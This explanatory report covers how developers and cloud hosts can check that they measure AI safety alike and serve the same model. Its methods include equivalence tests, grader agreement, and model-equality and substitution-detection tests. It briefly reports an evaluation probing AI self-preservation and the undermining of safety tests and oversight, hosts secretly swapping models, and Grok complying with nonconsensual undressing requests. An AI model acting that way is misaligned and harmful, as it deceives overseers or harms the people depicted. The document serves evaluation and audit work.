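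### Showing that two results are equivalent

Companies will more often want to show that their channels are equally safe. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough to show this, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Suppose the developer and the host use 50 prompts each and find 2 and 5 harmful answers respectively. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in the rate of harmful answers runs from roughly −4 to 16 percentage points. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but the host's rate could still be 16 points higher. If companies could claim equivalence on this basis, they would have an incentive to test as little as possible.

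The two one-sided tests procedure requires positive evidence of similarity. The organisations first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that they agree does not matter. Suppose they choose 2 points. They then test the hypothesis that the host's rate is higher than the developer's by 2 points or more, and separately the hypothesis that it is lower by 2 points or more. They declare the rates equivalent only if the data reject both. With an observed difference d and a margin δ, this requires

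(d − δ)/SE < −1.645 and (d + δ)/SE > 1.645

at the usual 5 per cent level. The result is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and 2 points.

This takes many more prompts than most people would guess. If both true rates equal p, the number needed at each site is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5 per cent level and the 1.282 to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true rates are equal. With true rates of 3 per cent and a margin of 2 points, each site needs about 1,250 independent prompts. If the sites then found 38 and 41 harmful answers, the 90 per cent interval for the difference in rates would run from −0.9 to 1.4 points, which is within the margin, so they could claim equivalence. With 400 prompts each, they could only just claim equivalence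 if both found 12 harmful answers, and could not if one found 12 and the other 13.

Even 1,250 is a low estimate, because the calculation assumes no true difference. If the host's true rate were 4 per cent, which is still inside the margin, each site would need about 4,200 prompts for the same power. If both rates stayed at 3 per cent but the margin were halved to 1 percentage point, each site would need about 5,000.

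Statistics cannot determine how large the margin should be. If the base rate is 3 per cent, a margin of two percentage points allows the host to give up to two-thirds more harmful answers, which may be acceptable for rude language but is hard to defend for help with weapons. The organisations should record the margin before testing, as they would any planned difference between their evaluations. The International Network considers such preregistration best practice, with evaluators approving the experiments and a draft report before they start working with the model.

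If a release committee only wants to know whether the host's service is worse than the developer's, one of the two tests is enough, with about 900 prompts per site. Both tests are needed to check whether the two organisations measure in the same way, because a host that finds much less harm than the developer may be worse at finding it.

### Whether the graders agree

The difference between 12 and 26 harmful answers could come entirely from the graders. To check, the developer and the host can have both graders judge the same 400 answers. Suppose they get the following counts.

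| | Host's grader: harmful | Host's grader: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's grader: harmful | 10 | 2 |
| Developer's grader: safe | 16 | 372 |

The graders agree on 382 of the 400 answers, or 95.5 per cent. That sounds excellent, but nearly all the answers are safe, so the graders would agree most of the time even if they chose at random in the same proportions. The agreement expected from chance is 0.03 × 0.065 + 0.97 × 0.935, or about 90.9 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders actually fill:

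κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

In this example kappa is (0.955 − 0.909)/(1 − 0.909), or about 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 28 answers that at least one grader called harmful, both graders called only 10 harmful. The host's grader is also much stricter, a difference that can't be seen from kappa, so a report should include the counts as well. Kappa also depends on how common harmful answers are, so comparing it across very different sets of answers is risky.

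Graders can agree closely and still be wrong, since two graders built on the same language model may share the same mistakes. The International Network therefore recommends checking a model grader's judgements against people's on a representative sample, and keeping the grader's logs as well as those of the model under test.

Two organisations with separate results can exchange transcripts and grade each other's answers. If the host's grader marks 26 of the host's answers as harmful but the developer's grader marks only about 12 of them, little evidence remains that the host's service is worse than the developer's. The exchange is useful even when the totals match, because lenient grading can hide a weak safeguard.

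### Attempts at shared procedures

Government AI safety institutes have tried to align their methods by testing models together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) presented the pilot as a proof of concept for international testing, and one lesson was that small differences in method could affect the results.

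*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second exercise, in which Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The institutes had both people and a language model grade the tests in ten languages, and found that the language model's reliability varied. A company that uses one automated grader for all its markets may therefore be applying a different standard in each.

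The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, was about agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Singapore's institute led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain's led the cybersecurity work, which the EU's AI Office helped to run, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute says the aim was to refine best practices for testing, so the main product was advice on method rather than a ranking of models. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

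These exercises are the closest precedent for several organisations running one test together. They were easier in one respect than joint testing between companies, because the institutes had no product to sell and nothing to lose if their results disagreed.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to support misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. It used simulated situations and switched off some safeguards external to the models. On these tests, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did as well as Anthropic's own models or better.

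OpenAI (2025) published its half on the same day. In its tests of hallucination, or confidently stating falsehoods, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more false statements. The ranking of the two companies' models therefore depends largely on whether the scoring rule treats a refusal as caution, failure or neither.

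Each company applied its own method to both companies' models, so the comparisons within each half of the exercise share a harness and a grader. But the exercise did not test whether OpenAI and Anthropic would get the same result from running the same test on the same model, which is what a developer and its host need to know. Each company knows its own models better and may be better at eliciting their abilities. Some external safeguards were off, so the results reflect the models more than the products people use.

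The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has published more general guidance, NIST AI 800-2. NIST has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest public version of the guidance appears to be the initial draft of January 2026. It is voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at developers, companies that deploy models and outside evaluators. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. NIST asked commenters which practices were established and which were still emerging, suggesting that it did not regard the draft as a settled standard.

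In December 2025, CAISI hosted a meeting of International Network members and industry representatives in San Diego. NIST (2026) describes a "preliminary consensus" at the meeting that reflects many of CAISI's efforts. The Network's guidance builds on the CAISI draft but leaves agents mostly to other documents, though it says many of its practices apply to them. The guidance also leaves out safeguard testing. It therefore suits Wren's virus questions better than the coding tool's hacking tasks or attacks on the chat app's filters.

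The International Network recommends that evaluators compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies, which may reveal that a provider is serving the model badly. This recommendation needs care when two organisations want to check each other, because an evaluator who looks for errors only when the scores disagree will tend to agree with the developer. The host should examine some of its matching results just as closely.

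A better check for Wren would start with the developer and the host testing the same reference copy in the same configuration. If their results were not equivalent, the problem would lie in their methods, and exchanging transcripts would show whether the graders were responsible. Once the results matched, each could test its own channel, and any remaining difference would more likely come from the service than the methods. Chemistry laboratories similarly check one another's instruments by measuring samples from the same batch.

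### The minimum record

ISED proposes that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest. The International Network adds technical details, including the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates, and the elicitation settings that evaluators tried and rejected. Another organisation could use the combined record to repeat the test or explain a difference in results. If the host had used 40 requests in ten wordings each, its entry for its 26 harmful answers might look like this.

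| Item | The host's record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate how often the cloud service gives harmful answers to business customers on default settings |
| Model | Wren, checkpoint 14, on the host's own servers at 8-bit precision |
| Configuration | No system prompt, no tools, default filters on |
| Tasks | Version 2.1 of the shared set: 40 requests in English, each in ten wordings |
| Harness | Version 3.0, with the code's identifier; repeats a request once after a timeout |
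| Elicitation | Prompts fixed in advance; no further attempts to get past the filters |
| Sampling and attempts | Temperature 1, standard reasoning effort, one attempt per prompt |
| Grader | A named language model with the shared rubric; people checked 100 answers, with the counts and kappa attached |
| Scoring rule | Partial help counts as harmful; a refusal counts as safe |
| Result | 26 of 400, or 6.5 per cent; 95 per cent interval 1.9 to 11.1, allowing for clustering |
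| Comparison | Equivalence margin of 2 points, agreed before the test |
| Limits | No other languages and no long conversations |
| Interests | The host ran the test and sells the service |

The host should also keep the full logs, because a later dispute about how the grader treated a particular answer can't be settled from a summary. It doesn't have to publish all of this. ISED advises withholding dangerous datasets, methods for bypassing safeguards, and enough of the test set to stop later models from training on it. But it distinguishes the public from trusted bodies such as governments, and from developers and system owners, who may need detailed findings to fix a weakness. The host could therefore publish the table and send the prompts and transcripts to Wren's developer in confidence.

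## Checking that a cloud host serves the model that was tested

According to its record, the host runs Wren's checkpoint 14 at 8-bit precision with the default filters on. Customers who rely on the developer's virus questions assume that the record is accurate and that the host's setup does not change the result. Either assumption can be wrong even if the host is honest, because turning a file of weights into a working service takes many technical decisions.

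### What a host can change under the same name

Numerical precision is the number of bits the host uses to store each number in the model. Lowering the precision, which is called quantising the model, saves money because the model needs less memory. For example, 4-bit weights take up about a quarter as much memory as 16-bit ones. Quantising rounds these numbers, which slightly changes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model might produce next.

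The chat template is the code that turns a conversation into the single string of text the model reads, with markers showing where each turn begins. Models learn one exact format during training and can behave strangely in another. Decoding defaults are the sampling settings that apply when the customer chooses none. They include temperature and top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. A host can also add filters, insert its own hidden system prompt before the customer's, shorten the text it accepts, or route some requests to a cheaper model.

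Services that share a model's name can differ. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in the last quarter of 2025. Hosts' listed prices varied less than their speed, maximum text length, supported features and handling of errors. The researchers belong to the team behind AI Ping, a service that routes requests between hosts, and they used its logs. They therefore have a commercial interest in one of their main findings, that routing cut the cost of using one model by 37.8 per cent compared with using the official service directly. They do not claim that every host served the same checkpoint, so the study is evidence that the services differ but not that the models do.

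There is no standard for which changes are acceptable. A reasonable rule is that a change is legitimate if the host intends it, discloses it and repeats the tests it could affect. Lower precision, an extra filter and a safety prompt can all satisfy that rule. A wrong template or an ignored setting is a fault, because nobody chose it. Secretly sending requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one is deception.

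A low score alone does not distinguish these cases. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes how the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics exam 32 times on each of several hosts. The median score was 93.3 per cent on the best hosts, 80 per cent on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7 per cent on CompactifAI. CompactifAI openly sells compressed models, though it advertises that they keep their original accuracy. Azure's lower score was due to a fault in its old version of vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. That version ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort and used the medium setting for every request. Microsoft fixed this, and within days Azure's score had also reached 93.3 per cent.

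### Replaying the developer's prompts

Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight Kimi models, built a public test for this problem. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* explains that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. The test covers tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to run a search or open a file.

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes an adapted version. The tester sends a host a fixed set of conversations, each with a list of available tools, and compares the responses with those Moonshot's official interface gave. The published set has 2,000 conversations, half of Moonshot's full set.

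The main measure, trigger similarity, is an F1 score for whether the model decided to call a tool. Suppose that on 100 conversations the official interface calls a tool 40 times, the host calls one 50 times, and they coincide on 36. The host's precision is 36/50, or 72 per cent, because that share of its calls matches an official one. Its recall is 36/40, or 90 per cent, because it made that share of the official calls. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

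F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

In this example it is 80 per cent. The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of the host's tool calls whose contents fit the format the tool requires. A host can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for instance if it calls tools at the right moments but with contents the tools can't use.

Moonshot's rough pass mark for trigger similarity is 0.73. Requiring a perfect match would be unreasonable because the model samples its answers, so even two runs through the official interface would not always match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites Moonshot's results as showing that some hosts reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity. That range is just below the pass mark, although the figures may come from a different version of the model.

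Trigger similarity can miss important differences between tool calls. If the model on the official interface searches for a chemical supplier and the host's copy searches for a recipe, the test counts a match because both called a tool. EvalScope keeps the official tool calls in its dataset so that later measures can compare their contents.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a wider test released with the company's Kimi K2.6 model. Moonshot had investigated complaints about low benchmark scores and traced many of them to wrong decoding settings. Its official interface now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. The new test first checks that a host enforces the required settings. Only hosts that pass go on to five benchmarks, which cover reading text in images, harder questions about images, mathematics, tool calls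 and programming. The mathematics questions need long answers, which can reveal memory bugs and quantisation damage that don't show up in short answers.

The full test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find problems before customers do, works on fixes with the developers of serving software, and plans a public leaderboard. This is probably the most complete published arrangement between a developer and its hosts. However, none of the benchmarks measures refusals or resistance to misuse, so a host could pass them all while its copy of the model gives more help with weapons than Moonshot's own service does.

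### How a template error disabled a model's tools

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* records an engineer's attempt to reproduce Moonshot's official results with vLLM. On about 4,000 requests, the official interface made 1,286 tool calls, all in the right format. The same model on vLLM attempted 248, of which 218 were usable.

Most of the missing calls were due to the prompt lacking a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. As a security precaution, vLLM passes a template only the settings that the template explicitly declares, and Kimi's template had not declared the setting that adds this marker. Without the marker, the model tended to continue the conversation as plain text instead of answering it.

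A second error appeared when an earlier message in the conversation was empty. vLLM converted the message into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt. Third, the vLLM software that reads the model's output discarded otherwise valid tool calls if the model labelled them in a slightly unusual way.

After Moonshot's engineers corrected the templates, the number of usable calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). Trigger similarity reached 83.57 per cent, well above the pass mark, but schema accuracy was only 76 per cent. Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's official interface prevents these by restricting which tokens the model can produce, a feature that vLLM lacked. The official interface also corrects unusual labels from earlier in the conversation before the model sees them.

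The official interface therefore includes more than the weights, and a host that runs the published weights perfectly may still not match it. Wren's developer and host would have to agree on whether they are comparing the models alone or the complete services.

Errors like these also matter for capability tests. If the host had made the template error with Wren, an evaluator who ran the hacking tasks through its service would have concluded that the model could barely use tools. Fixing a few lines of code would later have made the service far more capable, with no new checkpoint to prompt a retest.

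### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

A vendor verifier checks only the behaviour that its author thought to include. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, propose a more general check that compares everything the two services write in response to a set of prompts. The developer and the host would use it on Wren as follows.

They first choose the prompts and use the same decoding settings. Each then collects several answers to every prompt, because one answer from a model that samples at random is weak evidence of its usual behaviour. The main experiments used 25 prompts with 10 answers each.

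Next the researchers measure how similar the answers are. Their preferred measure, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Dividing by the length gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The measure is crude because inserting one word near the start shifts everything after it, but it needed fewer samples than the alternatives they tried.

They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity within each service's answers with the similarity between services:

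MMD = E[k(d, d′)] + E[k(h, h′)] − 2E[k(d, h)]

Here d and d′ are two answers from the developer's copy to the same prompt, h and h′ are two from the host's, k is the similarity of a pair of answers, and E is the average over pairs and prompts. If both services run the same model, answers from different services should be about as similar as answers from the same service, and the MMD should be close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 within the developer's answers, 0.44 within the host's and 0.39 between the two. The MMD is then 0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.39, or 0.06.

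A permutation test shows whether 0.06 is more than chance would produce. The testers pool the answers, shuffle the labels "developer" and "host", and recalculate the MMD. Any difference between the shuffled groups is due to chance. After 1,000 shuffles, they count how often the MMD was at least 0.06. If that happened 12 times, the p-value is 0.012, and they would reject the hypothesis that both sources have the same distribution of answers at the usual 5 per cent level. A developer that can draw unlimited answers from its own copy can instead compare the copy with itself many times, which may make the test more sensitive.

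In simulations with altered models, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, so it typically caught an altered model about three times in four. The alterations were quantisation and watermarking. Watermarking biases a model's choice of words so that its text can be identified later. The test could also detect a small amount of further training, even when the training used code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

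A test that finds no difference does not prove that the services are the same, which is also why comparing two safety scores requires an equivalence margin. A very large test, however, can detect a difference too small to matter. The size of the MMD helps in judging whether a difference matters, but nobody can directly translate it into a rate of harmful answers. On a programming benchmark, differences in MMD explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how far services' accuracy differed.

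### The 2024 results

The researchers used their test on 31 services in summer 2024, covering four of Meta's Llama models at nine hosts. They treated both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as faithful, so a service failed only if its answers differed from both. Eleven failed, including all of Perplexity's, and Amazon Bedrock had the next most failures. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did.

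At the time, only two hosts disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Fireworks reused stored answers to similar requests, and Together quantised its models. All of Together's services passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together, though the researchers state that they did not share the work with any of the hosts before publication.

These results are two years old and concern models that few people would choose today, so they are poor evidence about any current host. But they do show that undisclosed differences were common when someone first looked for them systematically, and that no audit cost more than a dollar.

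### Stricter tests that need the reference model

The rank-based uniformity test (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*) reduces the number of requests to the host by taking only one answer from it for each prompt. The tester also takes many answers, typically 100, from a trusted copy of the model, then uses that copy to score every answer by how unlikely its tokens are. The score is the average logarithm of each token's rank in the copy's list of candidates for that position, ordered from most to least likely.

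The host's answer then gets a rank between 0 and 1:

r = (L + U × S)/m

Here L is the number of trusted answers that score lower than the host's, S is the number that score the same, m is the total number of trusted answers, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the host's answer is more surprising than 83 of 100 trusted answers and ties with none, r is 0.83.

If both copies are the same, every rank is equally likely, and over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the host's copy tends to choose tokens that the trusted copy considers unlikely, they will bunch near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

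ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ[(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

where n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest rank. A large ω² is evidence that the models differ.

The prompts can be ordinary user requests, so a dishonest host can't easily recognise a test and send it to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues found that their method detected changes more reliably than the MMD test for the same number of requests. The changes included quantisation, harmful further training and a hidden prompt that gets the model to give forbidden answers. But the tester needs a copy of the model that reports the probability of each token, so most people can use the method only on open-weight models.

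DiFR is stricter because it removes most of the randomness. A model's random choices come from a stream of numbers, and anyone who knows the seed, the number that starts the stream, can reproduce it. Many serving programs add random noise to the model's raw score for each token and pick the token with the highest total. Karvonen and colleagues have the verifier run the host's answer through a trusted copy with the same seed, and calculate for each token

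δ = (ℓᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (ℓₕ + T × gₕ)

where ℓ is the trusted copy's raw score, T the temperature and g the noise. The subscript v marks the token that the verifier would have picked and h the one that the host returned. If they are the same token, δ is zero. A δ of 0.02 means that the two tokens nearly tied and a rounding difference could have decided between them. A δ of 3 is hard to explain that way.

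More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when the host had followed the agreed setup. With about 300 tokens of output, the method distinguished a 4-bit copy from a faithful one almost perfectly. A related method needs only two tokens, but the host must also send compressed data about the model's internal activity.

Even unaltered copies of a model can give different outputs, because the hardware and the batching of requests affect rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same input over 1,000 runs at a temperature of zero. They therefore collect results from several acceptable setups and flag only hosts outside that range. A wider range can make real changes harder to detect. When they accepted two types of graphics processor for one model, the method could not reliably detect an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

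Customers rarely know a host's seed, but they do not need it at a temperature of zero because there is no sampling noise. They can send requests at that temperature to the host of an open-weight model and check the answers against their own copy. The researchers tried this in a small case study on public services for Llama 3.1 8B.

### When a safeguard looks like a substitution

If the host adds a system prompt telling Wren to be helpful, harmless and honest, the wording of Wren's answers changes. The weights stay the same and the service may become safer, but a test that compares wording may wrongly indicate that the host has replaced the model.

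In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They changed each model's system prompt but not its weights, then counted how many models each test flagged as different. Every flag was therefore a false alarm about the weights. They compared the two older tests with their own, which offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three email programs, and records which one it picks. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and changing the prompt usually affects these preferences less than it affects wording.

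| What the researchers added | Model equality test | Rank-based test | Tool-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety prompt | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Instructions for working as an agent | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Blank, short or long general prompts | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The models were few and small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a system prompt of a single blank space made the model equality test flag three of the five. A host may also add a prompt that the customer cannot see. Wang and colleagues compared the number of tokens that 75 public services reported for a request with the number that the official template should produce, and the counts differed for 44 per cent of the services. Some of those services had added text, while others had used fewer tokens than expected or gave counts that varied.

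Of nine public services tested next, the model equality test accepted one as genuine, the rank-based test accepted two and the tool-choice test accepted seven. Nobody outside the hosts knows which services were genuine, so these results don't show which test was correct.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also looks for a signal that survives a change of prompt. The tester asks for obscure numerical facts that the reference model can only just recall, or that it gets wrong in the same way every time. Another model will often give a different answer. Before testing a host, the tester repeats the questions to the reference model to see how often its answers change. If 12 of 200 answers change, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 11 per cent. A host whose answers differ from the reference on 40 of the 200 has a rate of 20 per cent, well above that, and a binomial test would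 flag it.

This test caught all 155 substitutions by a model of similar or lower price and gave no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. It also flagged 7 of 28 services on six resale platforms. An audit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the researchers had prepared the questions.

A dishonest host can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. The tool-choice test did not detect the substitution when GPT-4o-mini handled half the requests and GPT-4o handled the rest. In simulations where 15 per cent of requests were affected, a version of the KBF test detected the substitution 95 per cent of the time. Each research team found that its own test did best in experiments the team had designed, so an independent comparison would be useful.

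Insensitivity to the system prompt makes a test better at identifying the weights but less useful for judging safeguards. The host could remove Wren's safety prompt, or turn off a filter that these questions never trigger, and still pass both of the newer tests. The older tests might detect a missing prompt but could not distinguish it from an added one. A test of the weights therefore helps show whether the developer's virus score applies to the host, but testers still need to attack the host's own service to check its safeguards.

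### What a match tells a safety evaluator

The tests can also miss a reduction in numerical precision. Wang and colleagues compared quantised copies of two models with the originals. None of the three tests detected either 8-bit copy. At 4 bits, the two older tests detected both copies and the tool-choice test detected one. Gao and colleagues had detected 8-bit copies well in their simulations, so detection seems to depend on the model, the rounding method and the details of the test.

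These experiments measured whether a test could detect the change, not whether the quantised models refused fewer harmful requests. A copy could produce visibly different text and still refuse just as often. It could also pass an equality test on Wikipedia passages while being slightly easier to persuade to do something harmful, because the prompts included no harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues warn that quantised or retrained copies can compromise safety, but their main results are also about detection.

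The host therefore can't use a passed equality test as evidence that 8-bit Wren is as safe as the original. It needs to run the refusal test and the attack on safeguards at both precisions, with everything else the same, and compare the results against the agreed margin. An equality test is most useful afterwards, for checking with little effort that the service still runs the copy the host tested.

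### Closed models

If only the developer and the host have copies of Wren's weights, an outsider cannot run the rank-based test or DiFR, because both need a trusted copy that the tester controls.

Outsiders can still collect answers from the developer's official interface and compare them with the host's. Wang and colleagues did this for nine OpenAI models sold through the reseller OpenRouter and found no difference for any of them. However, the official interface may have its own hidden prompts and filters, so a mismatch does not show which service changed. A match shows only that the two services behave alike, not that either runs the checkpoint described in the developer's system card. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for a version available through only one channel, such as the ministry's.

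Gao and colleagues note that the reference can also be an earlier sample from the same service. An outside evaluator who tests the host's version of Wren could save some ordinary answers on the same day. Anyone with those answers could later check whether the service had changed since the evaluation, but not whether the host was serving the right model at the time.

The developer and the host can do much better because both have the weights. They could first agree on a written specification of the checkpoint, template, precision, decoding defaults and software version. The developer would keep a reference copy that follows it exactly. Its own live service would be a poor reference because developers make serving errors too. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens, so English answers sometimes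 contained Thai or Chinese characters.

If the developer has approved 8-bit precision for the host, the reference copy should also be 8-bit. The comparison then checks whether the host does what it agreed to, while the separate safety tests show whether 8-bit precision was acceptable. The two companies can first run DiFR on test requests with shared seeds and with the host's filters and extra prompts turned off. If the copies match, the companies can turn the filters and prompts back on, confirm that the setup matches the documentation, and test the safeguards of the complete service.

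The developer should repeat some checks without warning through an ordinary customer account, because a host could treat requests differently if it recognises them as tests. It should also repeat them whenever the host updates its software, because Azure's score changed with the software version even though the weights stayed the same.

Customers could take part without seeing the weights. The developer could run a fresh set of harmless prompts on the reference copy each month, using the host's declared configuration, and publish several answers to each. A customer would send the same prompts to the host and run the MMD test on the two sets of answers.

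## Which companies in a group a safety standard binds

Wren's developer and host can keep comparing their copies of the model for as long as both want to, but whether anyone can make them do so depends on which companies the rules bind. A safety framework binds the company that wrote it, though dozens of its sister companies may use its model. In California, New York and Illinois, further legal duties fall on the company that trained the model, and in the European Union they fall mainly on the company that puts it on the market under its own name.

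### Whose name is on the framework

Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI (which makes the Grok models) all published safety frameworks in 2025. The table describes xAI's August version and the other companies' February versions. Companies revise these documents often, and Google replaced its February version that September.

| Company | Unit that issued the framework | Who reviews the results or decides |
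|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft | The executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates |
| Google | Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory | Councils within Google DeepMind, or a compliance council for Google as a whole |
| Meta | Meta | A leadership team, which can approve a release or require more tests or safeguards |
| Amazon | Amazon | The senior vice-president for the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel receive any result above a threshold |
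| xAI | xAI | Designated "risk owners" |

A safety standard can have one company's name on its cover without making clear which companies in the group must follow it. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells coding tools built on language models, and many Google products use models from Google DeepMind. The 2025 texts give little detail about subsidiaries.

If Wren's developer promises to test "our frontier models", the promise might cover Wren wherever anyone offers it, so someone would have to test the homework helper's filters. It might instead cover only the version the developer supplies, so the subsidiary could loosen a filter without further review.

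Loose wording makes this worse, because two subsidiaries could apply the same rule in opposite ways and both comply with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, found that many attach phrases such as "as appropriate" to important actions and leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. On risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20 per cent, though a company that matched its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 75.

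Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. Without such an officer, a subsidiary's staff may not know whom to ask for an exception to the safety standard and could end up granting it themselves.

The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues also scored written commitments. A company may do more than it has promised in writing, but outsiders can hold it only to those written promises.

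### Three ways to organise the testing

A group can give all its testing to one central team. The results are easy to compare because the same people use the same harness and graders. The main drawback is delay. If a group has 20 products that each change once a month, and each retest takes a team three working days, retesting takes 60 team-days a month. One team has about 21, so the group needs three teams or has to let some changes through untested. A busy team typically fails by testing the shared model thoroughly and assuming that the products built on it are fine. It may also know too little about a product's users, such as how ten-year-olds talk to a homework helper.

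Alternatively, each unit can test its own products against a central standard. This keeps testing close to the people who understand the product, but every unit needs trained testers, and someone has to keep their methods aligned. Over time, units tend to interpret the standard differently. They also have a reason to be lenient, because they grade their own products shortly before they hope to launch them. A central team can limit both problems by regrading a sample of transcripts from every unit.

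Letting units set their own standards takes the centre almost no work and lets each unit move quickly. It works reasonably well for harms that only one product can cause, but badly for misuse. Suppose the chat app handles 95 per cent of the group's traffic and helps with 2 per cent of harmful requests, while the homework helper handles the other 5 per cent and helps with 10 per cent. The group's average is 2.4 per cent, which may look acceptable to its directors. But someone who wants help with a virus can go straight to the homework helper, which helps with 10 per cent of harmful requests.

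For most groups, it is probably best to split testing between a central team and the individual units. The central team would test what the model's weights make possible, since those results largely carry over between products, and would set a minimum standard against misuse that no unit could lower. Units would add tests for their own users. A group with only two or three products could test everything centrally.

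Any of these arrangements works better if someone can stop a release anywhere in the group. OpenAI accepted such an authority in October 2025, when it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) under a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. It agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its Safety and Security Committee would remain a committee of the Foundation's board. The committee oversees safety practices at OpenAI and the affiliates OpenAI controls, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

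The committee's authority over a company therefore depends on who controls that company. A similar committee at Wren's developer would have authority over the homework company but not over the host, however many customers the host served. OpenAI's undertakings also concern who can intervene, and they don't specify whether every product has to pass the same tests.

### Grok's image limits in January 2026

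xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, so the two companies belonged to one group when Grok's image editing caused a scandal. People could use Grok through an account on X that replied to posts, or through a separate app and website. In early January 2026, users were asking the account on X to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs that other people had posted.

On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from the account. The Verge reported the same day that free users could still edit images elsewhere, including on Grok's own app and website. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. Guardian reporters then used the standalone Grok to turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and were able to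 post the videos on X.

In a larger test, Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. Reuters found that the Grok account on X had meanwhile stopped producing such images in large numbers. Two weeks after the announcement, the limits on X therefore still did not reliably apply to the standalone chatbot.

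The chatbot's rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent between the two rounds. xAI may have partly fixed the problem, but the fall could also be due to chance, because with so few requests its 95 per cent interval runs from about −3 to 32 points. It is also unclear from the tests why the two channels differed. Someone may have decided to leave the app unchanged, or engineers may have fixed the most public channel first and been slow to fix the rest.

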